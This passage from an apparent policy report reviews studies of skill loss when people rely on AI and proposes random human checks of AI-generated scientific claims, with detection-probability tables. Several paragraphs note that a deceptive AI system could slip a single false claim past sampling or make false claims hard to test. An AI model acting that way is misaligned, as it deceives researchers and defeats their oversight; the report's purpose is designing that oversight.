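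Some direct evidence that people can lose skill when they rely on AI comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres began using AI and in 22.4% during the three months after. Any loss of skill would have appeared within three months, but the two periods involved different patients, who were not randomly assigned, so something else may explain part of the drop.

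Two experiments tested how using AI affected people who were still learning. In a 2025 study of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone sat without AI. Students with a version that gave hints did even better in practice, and their exam results were not clearly worse. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding faults.

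That last result is worrying because checking depends on finding faults. However, none of these studies measured laboratory work, and the two on learning covered short periods. Skills also decay at different rates. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots could still fly by hand quite well but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. If scientists are similar, they may keep manual skills such as pipetting long after they stop noticing when a result looks wrong.

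To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested that they take manual control for a short time in every shift, or train on a simulator if that was impossible. She also thought the most reliable automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least experience. By that reasoning, a few courses without AI at the start of a scientist's career won't be enough, and some people will have to keep doing real experiments.

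### A minimal arrangement

People could get that practice by regularly checking a small random sample of important claims. The version below is original to this report, and nobody has tried it. It covers claims that, if false, could injure people or misdirect a lot of research before anyone noticed the error, such as a claim about a drug target that is about to enter trials or a theory that many AI systems will build on.

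1. The laboratory deposits each consequential claim with an outside body, along with the raw data, the analysis and a record of which AI systems it used.
2. The body then draws the claims to check at random, for example with dice.
3. People decide how to test each one. They choose at least one test that the AI didn't suggest.
4. They run the test themselves with ordinary software and instruments that they have calibrated against national standards. Where possible they start from a fresh sample, because a file can contain only what an earlier instrument recorded.
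5. The body publishes every result, including a list of the claims that people could not check.

Human checks will miss some errors. If a fraction f of the claims are false and a check catches a false claim with probability d, the chance that n checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

With d = 0.5, so that people catch only half of the false claims they examine, the formula gives these figures:

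| Share of claims that are false | 20 checks | 60 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 64% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |

The total number of claims hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. Checking 60 claims out of 100,000 is about as informative as checking 60 out of 1,000, so the cost needn't grow as AI systems produce more. If an average check cost $50,000 (an assumption, since costs vary enormously), 60 a year would cost $3 million, while the NSF network will cost about $100 million a year.

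Random sampling is good at finding a widespread fault, such as an error shared by all the claims from one AI system, but it will probably miss a single false claim. If people check 60 claims out of 1,000, a particular false claim has a 6% chance of being drawn and a 3% chance of being caught. A deceptive system that needed to get only one false claim accepted would usually succeed. So people should always check a claim directly before acting on it in a way they can't reverse, and use the random sample for the rest.

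If people check 60 claims and none fails, they can be 95% confident only that no more than about 5% of all the claims would fail such a check. If they catch only half of the false claims they check, up to about 10% of the claims could still be false.

If 5% of true claims failed their checks because of human mistakes, 60 checks a year would produce about three false alarms. A second group should therefore investigate each failure, using a different method where one exists. If that group confirms the failure, the body should look for the same fault in other claims from the same AI system.

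Sixty checks a year would give each of five groups about one a month, enough for the same people to keep choosing tests, handling samples and arguing over odd results. The groups should include trainees. Public facilities could supply the larger instruments, and a device as basic as the one with the 1975 processor might be enough for simple measurements.

The body that draws the sample shouldn't take money or free tools from AI developers. Public funding doesn't guarantee independence either. Kovac reports that a proposed US rule would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal grants. If bodies in two countries each drew their own sample, pressure from one government would be less effective.

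If people can't check a claim they have drawn for checking, they shouldn't replace it with an easier one. Otherwise an AI system could protect its false claims by making them hard to test, and the published failure rate would be too low. If people draw 60 claims and can't check 15 of them, the body should report that about a quarter of the claims are beyond people's ability to check, and that its results apply only to the kind of claim they can still check. If that share rises from year to year, people are losing control of measurement, even if every claim they check is true.
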